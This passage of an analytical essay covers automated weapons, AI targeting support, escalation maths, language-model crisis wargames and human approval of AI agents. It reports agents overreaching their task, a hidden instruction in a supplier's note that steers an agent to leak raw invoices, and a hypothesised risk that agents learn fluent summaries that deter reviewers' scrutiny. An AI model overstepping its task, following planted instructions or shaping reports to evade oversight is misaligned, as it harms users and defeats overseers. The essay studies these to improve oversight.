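On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing, but the crew told the captain it was descending towards the ship and gaining speed.

The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructs the sequence from the ship's tapes. Seven minutes and five seconds passed between detecting the airliner and deciding to fire. The captain, who was fighting Iranian gunboats, learned of a possible threat about four minutes before the decision and had less than a minute to make the final choice. Early on, an operator had picked up a military IFF code, probably from another aircraft at the airport, which Iran's air force also used, and announced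 that the contact was an F-14 fighter. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial aircraft, but the crew continued to label it an F-14.

Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation for the false altitude reports. Under stress, a person who expects an attack may reject information that doesn't fit and misperceive the rest. The captain's air defence adviser had the correct altitude on a console in front of him, but relied on a colleague who was shouting that the aircraft was descending. The captain's large screens could not show altitude in real time. Having a person decide did not help, because the people around the captain gave him a mistaken account instead of the accurate data.

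The reviewing officers disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. General Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, since the aircraft had come from a partly military airfield, ignored warnings and was heading for the ship. He held Iran mainly responsible for letting an airliner fly into a battle. The Navy had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and Iran rejected it and sued in the International Court of Justice before the two governments settled in 1996. If Crowe was right about the altitude, a rule that treats any silent, approaching aircraft as hostile could have led the crew to shoot down the airliner even if everyone had read the screens correctly. A computer applying the same rule might also have fired.

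Such mistakes still happen. In December 2024 the US cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and nearly hit another. The Navy's inquiry, reported in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, blamed too little joint training, weak backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group of ships. In March 2026, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three US F-15Es, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe*. All six crew members survived. Sources quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* suspected that at least one Kuwaiti fighter jet was responsible, which would make this a pilot's mistake, but the investigation was still open.

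### AI decision support in 2025 and 2026

The best-documented military decision support system is the Maven Smart System, which the US data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It combines intelligence, helps staff find and rank targets, and helps match weapons to them, much like the assignment methods described earlier. Unlike Patriot's automatic mode, it does not fire anything.

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials said Maven helped identify priority targets and choose weapons in the campaign that began on 28 February 2026. Most of the details about the system come from Palantir. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, the company's public demonstrations show software that draws on more than 150 sources, outlines possible targets in yellow and friendly forces in blue, and proposes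 a weapon for each target. The demonstrations do not show how often these proposals are right in combat. Maven also includes Anthropic's language model Claude, but Defense One (2026) cautions against crediting Claude with the work of the larger system.

Maven had more than 20,000 active users in March 2026, and by September more than 100,000 personnel were using it, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The Pentagon's AI chief said in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. NATO acquired its own version in 2025.

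Most of the published measurements concern speed. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, describe an Army demonstration in which 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had required 2,000 in 2003. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times what was possible before. In testimony to Congress, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, also presents faster targeting as proof that the strategy works.

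The faster a system recommends targets, the less time people have to review each one. The head of the US agency that analyses satellite imagery said at a Palantir conference that Maven can produce 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. If 20 people had to review them all, each recommendation would get 72 seconds of one person's time. At 1,000 a day, with 20 people on duty around the clock, each would get about 29 minutes. The real figures depend on how many people check targets and how much they prepare in advance. DefenseScoop reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. They could do so at either rate, but at 1,000 an hour they would have little time to question each target.

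There is much less evidence on accuracy. A missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on the first day of the war killed more than 170 people, mostly pupils. Klare cites a New York Times report that a continuing US investigation had found the United States responsible, but that finding does not establish whether Maven played a part. In *Maven's dawn*, written for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined Maven's early use in Somalia. He reports that civilian harm rose after AI was introduced and finds no evidence that the technology reduced it. The Trump administration had also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year Maven began, which could explain the rise. Still, the rise counts against the claim that AI targeting had already made strikes safer.

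### How machines might escalate a crisis

In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, describes how automated responses could lead to a "flash war". The argument is that rival states both automate their responses because delay would put them at a disadvantage. Each side's system then reacts to the other's latest action, too fast for political leaders to find out in time to intervene. Since the original trigger may be a false alarm, two states could end up fighting although neither had decided to attack.

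Whether the exchange grows depends on both sides together. Let *a* be the average number of hostile acts with which state A answers each hostile act by B, and let *b* be B's answer to each act by A. After one full exchange, each original act has led to *ab* new ones, so *ab* plays the role that *r* played for a single response loop, with the exchange fading below 1 and growing above it. When it fades, one initial act by A leads to a total of

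(1 + *b*) / (1 − *ab*)

acts, including the first. If *a* is 1.5 and *b* is 0.5, the product is 0.75 and ten initial missiles lead to about 60 in all. The exchange dies away although A overreacts every time. If *b* rises to 0.8, the product is 1.2 and the exchange grows, although B still answers with less than it receives. In the 1930s, the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson found a similar condition for arms races, which grow when the two sides' reactions to each other outweigh the restraints on them.

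This condition does not depend on speed. If *ab* is 1.5, the exchange grows about tenfold in six rounds, which take six days at one round a day but one minute at ten seconds a round. Automation can therefore make a crisis more dangerous without making either side more aggressive. Conversely, fast systems that react weakly will end an exchange quickly.

Like *r*, the product would not stay constant in a real crisis. A government might ignore one stray drone but answer a hit on an air base with ten missiles. The product could then be below 1 for small incidents and above 1 for large ones, so a crisis could seem stable until an incident was large enough to push the product above 1.

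### Are the premises true?

Delay is certainly dangerous for a battery under attack by ballistic missiles, but usually much less so for a government considering retaliation. A state with submarines at sea can answer an attack days later, so it gains little by letting a computer answer in seconds. A state that could lose most of its missiles on the ground is under more pressure to respond quickly, but automation may not save time even then. A Carnegie China report summarised in HSDL's *AI’s Role in National Security Crisis Decisionmaking* points out that leaders may need longer to check an AI system's output and understand the reasons for it.

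Automation can also reduce the pressure to respond quickly. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system meant to let officers in a protected bunker launch missiles if an attack had killed the leadership. People who worked on it later argued that it gave leaders a reason to wait, because they no longer had to launch on an uncertain warning to be sure of a response. This is a disturbing way to gain time, since the system could itself fail.

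There is some evidence that systems react to each other's reactions. The F-16 and the Patriot battery did so in 2003, with a pilot completing the exchange. But interceptors aimed at incoming missiles normally give the attacker nothing new to shoot down. A chain of reactions can form only if at least one side's automatic response looks like an attack to the other, for example because it strikes launchers or radars across a border.

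The weakest premise is that such exchanges would move too fast for political leaders to control. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile that landed in Pakistan. Pakistan protested and demanded a joint inquiry, but did not fire back. Eight months later, a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów. Early reports blamed Russia, but within a day Poland and NATO said that a stray Ukrainian air defence missile was the probable cause. In both cases governments had time to find out what had happened because no system was set to retaliate automatically. The cases show that a false trigger need not start a war, but they do not show how two automated forces would behave.

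False triggers will occur. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the warning false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. If 20 systems each had a 1% chance of a serious false alarm on any day of a crisis, the chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days would be 99.8% (1 − 0.99⁶⁰⁰), assuming that the errors were independent. Nobody knows the true rate, but it would be reckless to plan as if it were zero.

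The argument is therefore sound for one design, in which two hostile states both let machines strike targets outside their own territory. It is much weaker as a forecast, because no public evidence shows that any two states have connected their forces in this way, and interception alone does not connect them.

### Simulated crises

Real cases are scarce, so researchers have turned to simulations. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* describes a 2020 wargame by the research organisation RAND in which people played commanders with autonomous systems, and the speed of the systems led to unintended escalation. A single game shows that such an outcome is conceivable, but not how likely it is.

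Later studies had language models make the decisions for states. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated eight fictional countries, each run by a copy of the same model. Over 14 simulated days, each copy chose from 27 actions ranging from negotiations to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three situations, with ten runs of each. All five models escalated to some degree, even when the simulation began without a conflict, and the countries often built up their arms in response to one another. Nuclear attacks were rare. The most erratic model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training.

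That study had no human players, so it could not show whether the models were unusually aggressive. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts who had played through a crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices were broadly similar to the experts' but differed on particular actions. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made little difference to the models' choices, which is a serious flaw in a tool meant to represent different leaders.

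All those models are now obsolete. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer ones, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. They could choose actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. About 95% of the 21 games included at least one use of tactical nuclear weapons, though full-scale nuclear attacks were rare. No model surrendered or fully accommodated its opponent, and threats provoked a stronger response more often than they produced compliance. The models' response strengths were often above 1 in terms of the formula.

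The 95% figure comes from games with invented crises, whose rules determined what counted as winning and which actions were available, so it does not estimate the chance that an AI adviser would recommend nuclear war. Small changes in the setting also affected the results. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline, so a test without deadlines would have made it look much safer. Companies have since released stronger models, which may behave differently.

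None of the language-model studies tests the claim about speed, because the players took turns and a round could last as long as the computer needed. The studies also do not represent Patriot or Maven, neither of which decides whether to retaliate against a state. They are mainly useful as a warning to any government considering asking a language model for advice in a crisis. Such a government should test the model under many settings, including time pressure, and compare it with experienced people.

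### Can interception calm a crisis?

Supporters of automated interception reply that it gives leaders more time. A government whose cities are intact can investigate, negotiate or do nothing, but it would be under heavy pressure to strike back if an attack had killed thousands of its people.

The formula supports this reply if governments respond to damage rather than to the number of missiles launched. Suppose each side fires two missiles for every one that hits it. With no defences, *a* and *b* are both 2 and the product is 4. If each side intercepts 60% of incoming missiles, each missile fired provokes 0.8 missiles in return, the product falls to 0.64 and the exchange fades. If only one side has the defence, the product is 1.6 and the exchange still grows, though more slowly. If governments respond to every launch regardless of the damage, interception does not change the product.

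In April 2024, Iran fired about 300 drones and missiles at Israel in response to an Israeli strike on the Iranian consulate in Damascus. Israel and its partners stopped nearly all of them, and Israel answered with a small strike. The low damage made restraint easier, although American pressure also mattered. But Iran attacked again that October, and Israel began a much larger campaign in June 2025.

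A government that expects its defences to stop most of the retaliation may also be readier to attack, and its rival may respond by building more missiles. Interceptors run out, as the earlier examples showed, so a government may feel pressure to strike launchers before its stocks are gone. Interception also gives leaders time, which they may use to prepare an attack.

### What the 2010 flash crash can and cannot teach

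On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and then largely recovered. In *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, US regulators traced the crash to an investment fund's program for selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Economists still dispute how much of the crash this explains, but the mechanism is a clear example of systems reacting to each other's reactions.

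A simplified calculation shows how a crash can happen without the fund or the traders intending one. If traders resell each contract five times, every contract that the program sells adds six to the volume, and the program sells another 0.54 in response. If they resell it 11 times, the program sells another 1.08, so each round of selling is larger than the last.

At 2:45:28 pm, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped trading in the futures for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned and the price began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at absurd prices, and regulators introduced trading pauses for individual shares. The episode is encouraging for the escalation argument because a five-second interruption was enough to break the feedback.

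But no authority can stop two hostile states at once, as the exchange could stop all its traders, and nobody can cancel a missile strike the way exchanges could cancel trades. Falling prices eventually attract buyers, but mounting casualties tend to create new reasons to fight. Traders on an exchange also share a clock and a set of rules, while armed forces hide their systems' limits so that opponents cannot exploit them.

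Pauses can backfire even in markets. In January 2016, China introduced rules that stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. Prices hit both limits on two of the first four trading days, apparently in part because investors hurried to sell before the market closed. Regulators then suspended the rules. Similarly, a state that expected a ceasefire or forced pause within minutes might attack while it still could.

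States can still limit their own side of an exchange without a common authority. If B answers each hostile act with two of its own, A can keep the product of the two response rates below 1 by answering fewer than half of B's acts. A could let its batteries intercept automatically but require a political decision before any strike outside its territory. B might exploit that restraint, so A would need good enough defences and surviving forces to tolerate waiting. The pause would also have to be long enough for A's leaders to learn whether the first alarm was real.

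## What human reviewers can and cannot catch

Pausing an action for human review helps only if the reviewer can spot a mistake and stop it. In experiments, reviewers catch many of a machine's errors but seldom all of them, and they also block some correct actions. The value of requiring their approval depends on how much time and evidence they have and how much harm a wrong action would do.

### What makes approval a real check

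A reviewer needs enough time to examine the case, some information from outside the system under review, the competence to recognise an error, and the authority to refuse without suffering for it. Gaube and colleagues similarly write that an overseer must understand that action is needed and have enough control to take it. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm rarer or less severe, so a complete set of signatures does not prove that oversight works.

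All five conditions have to hold at once. If each holds in 90% of cases, independently of the others, all five hold in only 59% (0.9⁵). Strength in one condition rarely makes up for weakness in another. For example, extra time does little to help a reviewer who sees only an agent's own account of what it did.

Suppose a reviewer presses an approval button 480 times in an eight-hour shift, or once a minute without a break. A minute is enough to notice a payment to the wrong company but not to read a long script, which the prompt may not even show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a request to run a file called setup.py. The command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. A reviewer who knows payroll but not programming could not judge that code even with an hour to read it. If each refusal also stops the agent's whole job, and managers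 rank reviewers by jobs completed, this approval step meets none of the five conditions.

People in this position often stop reviewing. The same paper covers 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 cases, the prompts showed commands but not their effects. These reports cover only failures, so they can't be used to measure how often approval works. But two companies that sell agents, Anthropic and Perplexity, also name approval fatigue as a core weakness, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

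### Reviewer capacity

Three analysts working eight hours each have 1,440 minutes between them. That allows an average of 12 minutes per case if 120 cases arrive and 2.4 minutes if 600 arrive. Breaks and shift handovers reduce this time.

If a proper check takes 12 minutes, the team with 600 cases can check 120 of them properly or skim all 600 for 2.4 minutes each. Suppose 5% of the cases are wrong and a proper check catches 60% of those. A random 120 cases contain six wrong ones on average, of which the team catches 3.6. Skimming would catch as many if it found only 12% of the 30 wrong cases, but it would also expose five times as many correct actions to a mistaken refusal. Choosing the 120 by risk is better than choosing them at random. If the riskiest fifth of cases contains half of the wrong ones, proper checks catch nine on average, and skimming would have to catch 30% to match that.

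*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending people more cases can make a system less safe. In its example, a guard program that refers 500 actions a day to a person gets a worse result than one that refers five, because every referral tires the reviewer a little. This result comes from a model in which reviewers tire, not from observing people. It shows that too many referrals can reduce safety, but not how many are too many for a real team.

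### The net value of approval

Let *w* be the share of actions that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the reviewer catches, and *H* the harm a wrong action does. Let *f* be the share of right actions the reviewer blocks, *B* the loss from blocking one, and *D* the cost of delaying each action. Requiring approval is then worth, per action,

*wcH* − (1 − *w*)*fB* − *D*

The table uses *w* = 5%, *c* = 60%, *f* = 10%, *B* = 10 and *D* = 0.2.

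| Harm from a wrong action | Harm avoided | Loss from blocking right actions | Cost of delay | Net value per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.20 | −0.55 |
| 200 | 6.00 | 0.95 | 0.20 | +4.85 |

A reviewer with the same skill does harm in the first case and good in the second. Requiring approval breaks even when a wrong action costs about 38. Below that, better detection may not be enough. If a wrong action costs 20, a reviewer who caught every wrong action would still lose 0.15 per action, because 95% of actions are right and blocking some of them loses value. Cutting mistaken refusals from 10% to 4% would help more, bringing the net value just above zero.

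*H* includes only the harm that remains after any repair, so it is small for an account that staff can restore in minutes and large for a wiped disk. If the harm from delay is 5, approval is worth almost nothing even when the harm from a wrong action is 200. This is why automation is easier to justify for crews facing ballistic missiles than for crews watching aircraft.

Human approval also becomes less valuable as the machine improves. If only 0.5% of actions are wrong, requiring approval for every action produces a net loss of about 0.60 per action, even when each wrong action causes a loss of 200. An approval step that was once worthwhile may therefore stop being so after several generations of software.

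Darapaneni and colleagues model what share of an agent's actions should go ahead without review when mistakes in unreviewed actions spread to later ones. Under this model, 92% of actions should be reviewed if the expected harm from an unreviewed action is 80% of the cost of a review. But they assume that reviewed actions do no harm, and less review would be justified if reviewers missed four errors in ten. They also acknowledge that nobody has estimated the model's parameters from a real deployment.

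### Experiments on automation bias

Psychologists studying automation bias in simulated aircraft cockpits in the 1990s distinguished two kinds of error. People make errors of omission when they miss a problem because the machine raised no alert, and errors of commission when they follow the machine's wrong advice. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes from research on aviation and similar monitoring tasks that people make both. An approval step mainly guards against wrong actions that the machine proposes and does nothing about attacks that the machine never flagged.

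The largest military experiment is Horowitz and Kahn's 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes its design and repeats it with 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point. After five practice rounds, participants completed ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most of these rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and the participant could change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was still in training, and whether it was right.

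In the nine-country survey, people with a little knowledge of AI relied on it too readily and better-informed people were more careful, which the researchers call a Dunning–Kruger pattern. For the later comparison, Kahn and colleagues matched the cadets with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the public group switched to wrong AI advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%.

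The denominator of those percentages includes trials in which the AI was right, which makes it too large for judging a reviewer. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for age, practice scores and other differences, they estimated that about 18% of the public and 8% of the cadets followed it. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training, which is a sensible use of that information.

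Both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure probably overstates their distrust. Kahn and colleagues describe these as trials where the AI contradicted the participant, but the 1,592 trials for the public almost exactly match the number of easier rounds with any AI advice (702 people, five rounds each, 45% of them with an AI). Some of the trials may therefore be ones where people kept a correct answer because the AI agreed with it.

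The cadets had more training in using AI, but they also differed from the public in ways the survey did not measure, and they took the test three years later. The comparison offers some hope that training helps, but does not prove it. Distrust can also do harm. The *Vincennes* crew, for instance, had the airliner's true altitude on a console but relied on a colleague instead.

Experts do somewhat better on their own work, but they still make mistakes. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample, then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they switched to agree with the AI 67 times. In 29 of these cases they corrected a mistake, and in 38 they abandoned a correct judgement. Time pressure left the rate of switches from correct to wrong at about 7% but seemed to make the errors larger. The sample was too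 small for more than descriptive statistics.

Motivation may explain some of the variation between experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that found none tested experts on realistic tasks, whereas many of the others paid online workers to judge questions they had no stake in. Studies of online workers may therefore overstate automation bias among surgeons or fraud investigators, but they may be a fair guide to how someone reviews requests after approving hundreds in the same shift.

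*International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, in which participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion labelled as coming from an AI if the correction took extra work. An approval screen creates the same imbalance if approving a request takes one click but refusing it requires a written reason.

### People who approve AI agents' actions

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested approval directly by asking 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and let through 94.1% of the actions the task required. With the other costs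 in the worked example unchanged, having these reviewers approve every action would lose 0.16 per action if a wrong action cost 20 and gain 5.20 if it cost 200.

For a second group in Yan's study, a language model approved eight harmless actions and passed on the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach. This group had fewer decisions to make but blocked only 53.9% of the overreach. A third group wrote rules in advance that could allow a type of action, forbid it or require the agent to ask. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, saw about 11 prompts each, and blocked only about 40% of the overreach. Shortening the queue therefore does not guarantee better decisions, at least when the queue is already short. The people who reviewed all 18 actions spent less than two and a half minutes on them in total, so the study could not measure how well people review after six hours.

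Some of the approvals may have been deliberate. In the group asked to approve each action, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which the task did not request but many travellers would welcome. Yan filled the rule-writing group partly with later recruits, so its comparison with the others was not fully randomized. The participants' own impressions help little in judging the designs, because all three groups reported feeling highly in control.

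Violations are harder to catch when each step looks acceptable but the steps together break a rule. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, and the request does not show what the report contains.

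Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's rules. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's rules and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
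| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Better information made a large difference. The benefit of rearranging it is less certain, because the adjusted difference between the last two screens could plausibly be anywhere from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to four more. Reviewers also refused more harmless requests with the last screen than with the first. If that difference is real, and the other costs are as in the worked example, the extra errors caught would outweigh the extra refusals only when the cost of a wrong action is above about 36.

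Even with the best screen, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, they approved seven of 30 whether they saw the log or the rearranged facts. Real reviewers may do worse. Half the requests in this study were unsafe, and the earlier false-alarm experiment suggests that people who are used to seeing few real threats catch fewer of them.

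### Explanations and evidence

Having a system explain its decisions can make human review less reliable. According to Kahn and colleagues, research on automation bias has found that both simplistic and mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Hossain and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations made people rely too much on a system unless the explanations made its answer easier to check. They also cite an interface that helped people find an agent's errors faster but left them more confident when they were wrong.

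Reviewers can check a system's claim against evidence, whereas a fluent explanation of its reasoning can persuade them even when it is false. For a suspended account, the useful items are the login records and the new forwarding rule rather than a description of suspicious behaviour. The experiment by Hossain and colleagues supports showing such evidence, although their screens relied on a trusted record of what the agent did. In a separate test, their monitoring software detected 89% of violations, and a reviewer would have seen no warning of the rest.

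Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn of another danger in training agents on users' approvals. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent can learn to write confident summaries that discourage questions. This is plausible because detectors learn from wrong labels in a similar way, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a risk they have not measured.

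### Judging first

A reviewer who records a judgement before seeing the machine's answer cannot simply adopt that answer. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this order and cite early evidence that designs meant to reduce over-reliance are effective but unpopular with users.

In both the aircraft and the pathology experiments, some participants abandoned correct answers they had given before seeing the machine's advice. Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so they do not show how much the order helped. Answering before seeing the advice also takes as long as doing the task without the machine. A team with 12 minutes per case might manage it, but a team with 2.4 minutes would have to reserve it for the few irreversible decisions.

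### Second reviewers

If two reviewers each catch 60% of wrong actions independently, and either can block an action, together they catch 84%. They also block 19% of right actions, compared with 10% for one reviewer. With the figures in the worked example and a delay of 0.2 for the second review, adding the second reviewer is worthwhile only when the loss from a wrong action exceeds about 88.

The calculation overstates the benefit of a second reviewer, because two people who read the same misleading summary will often make the same mistake. The second reviewer may also look less carefully after learning that the first has approved. Hiding the first verdict and giving the second reviewer a different source, such as the raw log, would make shared mistakes less likely. Mitchell and colleagues list second checks among their proposals but do not test them. If all 600 daily cases needed two reviewers,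 the three analysts described above would have only 1.2 minutes for each check.

### Planted test cases

An organisation can add known errors to the review queue and count how many its reviewers catch. Airports already test X-ray screeners this way, using software that inserts images of weapons into scans of real bags. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 46% and 72%. This is far more informative than the approval rate, which can be high either because the system makes few errors or because reviewers miss them.

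Planting errors is a sound way to measure how well reviewers catch mistakes if the planted errors resemble real ones and the software cannot carry them out by accident. It is less clear that it helps reviewers catch more. Mitchell and colleagues propose using missed test cases to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare. Adding 30 to a queue of 600 cases that already contains 30 errors would raise the share of wrong cases from 5% to 9.5% and give reviewers 5% more cases to check. Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could use the results to grade staff, which would give reviewers a reason to hunt for the planted errors instead of the real ones.

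### Matching cases to the reviewer's load

Software could also send people fewer cases when they are busy. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, design such a system for submarines, where one sailor may have to watch for attacks on nearly a thousand networked devices while helping to track ships. The software would estimate workload from the submarine's data rather than from sensors attached to the sailor. For example, more than 15 nearby contacts or three manoeuvres in an hour would count as a high load. The software would then handle more of the minor alerts itself.

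The obvious danger is that the system would hide alerts just when an attack would do the most damage. Conklin and colleagues try to prevent this by estimating exposure to attack separately, so that open communications links lower the threshold for showing an alert, even to a busy sailor. They also keep every hidden alert for later audit and require the sailor to review a sample. They describe their central claim, that the submarine's data can predict when people review badly, as an untested hypothesis.

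An attacker who learns how such a system works could create the load on purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to exhaust reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries. A team can reserve some reviewers for high-risk cases so that a flood of minor ones cannot occupy everyone. As with the choice of 120 cases from 600, the benefit depends on how well the software ranks risk. Yan's results also suggest that people may still approve what it sends them.

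### Does oversight mainly move blame?

Critics argue that an approval step mainly supplies someone to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", who absorbs the blame for a system's failure much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The reviewer with 480 requests a shift fits this description, because the employer saves money by setting an impossible pace, and when something goes wrong, the log records that the reviewer approved it.

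Even good reviewers would be open to blame. A team that handled 600 cases a day and caught 60% of the 30 wrong ones would still approve 12 wrong actions. An inquiry into any one of them could find a clue that somebody missed and blame that person for missing it. The Army board that wanted to reprimand an officer after the second Patriot loss made this kind of judgement.

Blame can make reviews worse, because reviewers can protect themselves by blocking more actions, including right ones. Suppose fear of punishment leads reviewers to catch 70% of wrong actions instead of 60%, but to block 25% of right ones instead of 10%. In the worked example, the net value of approval then falls from 4.85 to 4.43 when a wrong action causes a loss of 200, and from −0.55 to −1.88 when the loss is 20.

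Human approval also prevents harm. The untrained reviewers in the studies by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues stopped many unsafe actions, all of which would have gone through without them. Removing reviewers would not make responsibility clearer either, because the employer could then blame the software's supplier.

This reply works only where reviewers have a fair chance of catching the error, so it does not apply to the reviewer who presses a button 480 times a shift. It does suggest how to divide responsibility between reviewers and managers. A reviewer who has ten minutes to read a clear warning and ignores it should answer for that. If the same reviewer has only 2.4 minutes for a check that takes 12, the manager who set the caseload should answer for the errors that pace makes likely. Mitchell and colleagues add that nobody should review work if they benefit from approving it, and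 that employers should reward careful review instead of volume.

To show that its approval step is more than a way to assign blame, an employer can record how long reviewers had for each case, what the screen showed them, how many planted errors they caught and what happened to those who refused to approve. An employer that has never measured what share of errors its reviewers catch has little basis for telling a court or the public that a human was in control.

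## Granting, limiting and withdrawing the authority to act

An organisation has to decide which actions a system may take without human approval. Requiring approval for every action wastes people's attention on trivial cases, but serious mistakes go unchecked if no action needs approval. The organisation also needs a way to withdraw the system's authority when the software changes, attackers adapt or results are worse than expected.

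### A rule for each kind of action

It makes sense to grant authority for one kind of action at a time, because the same software may be suited to act without approval on laptops but not on servers. The decision depends on reversibility (how fully and quickly someone can undo the action), reach (how many people, machines or places it affects) and harm from delay (what a real threat does while the system waits for a person).

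A system may act alone if staff can undo its mistakes before they do serious harm, if each action affects few people or systems, and if waiting for approval would do more harm than the mistakes a reviewer would prevent. Otherwise a person should approve the action. If waiting is dangerous, the system can take a smaller, reversible step that contains the threat while the person decides. When a mistake could imprison or kill someone, a person should decide using evidence from outside the system, however good the system's record is. Intercepting ballistic missiles is the main exception, because waiting can kill more people than acting.

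Some arithmetic helps with the ordinary cases. Suppose a mistaken action affects *n* people, costs each of them *h* an hour for *T* hours, and leaves each with lasting harm *R*. The total harm is

*H* = *n*(*hT* + *R*)

As before, let *w* be the share of actions that are wrong, *c* the share of those that a reviewer catches, and *D* the average cost of delaying an action. Leaving aside the right actions that a reviewer blocks, the system should act alone when

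*D* > *wcH*

Suppose 20% of a system's decisions are wrong and a reviewer catches 60% of those. Isolating a laptop by mistake costs its user $50 an hour for two hours, so *H* is $100 and review prevents $12 of harm per isolation. If waiting for approval at night lets attackers do $1,600 of damage per isolation on average, the system should act alone. Blocking a whole country's internet addresses for six hours might cut off 40,000 customers, each losing $5 an hour. *H* is then $1.2 million, and review prevents $144,000 of harm per block. The system should wait for a person's approval even if the delay cost $40,000.

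*T* includes the time before anyone notices the mistake. A technician can reconnect a wrongly disconnected laptop in two minutes, but if its owner is on holiday, the mistake may go unnoticed for two weeks. The formula also assigns a monetary value to *R*. This works for lost sales, but a fixed rule is better when the harm is a death or a month in detention.

| Action | Can staff undo it? | Reach | Cost of waiting | Who should have authority |
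|---|---|---|---|---|
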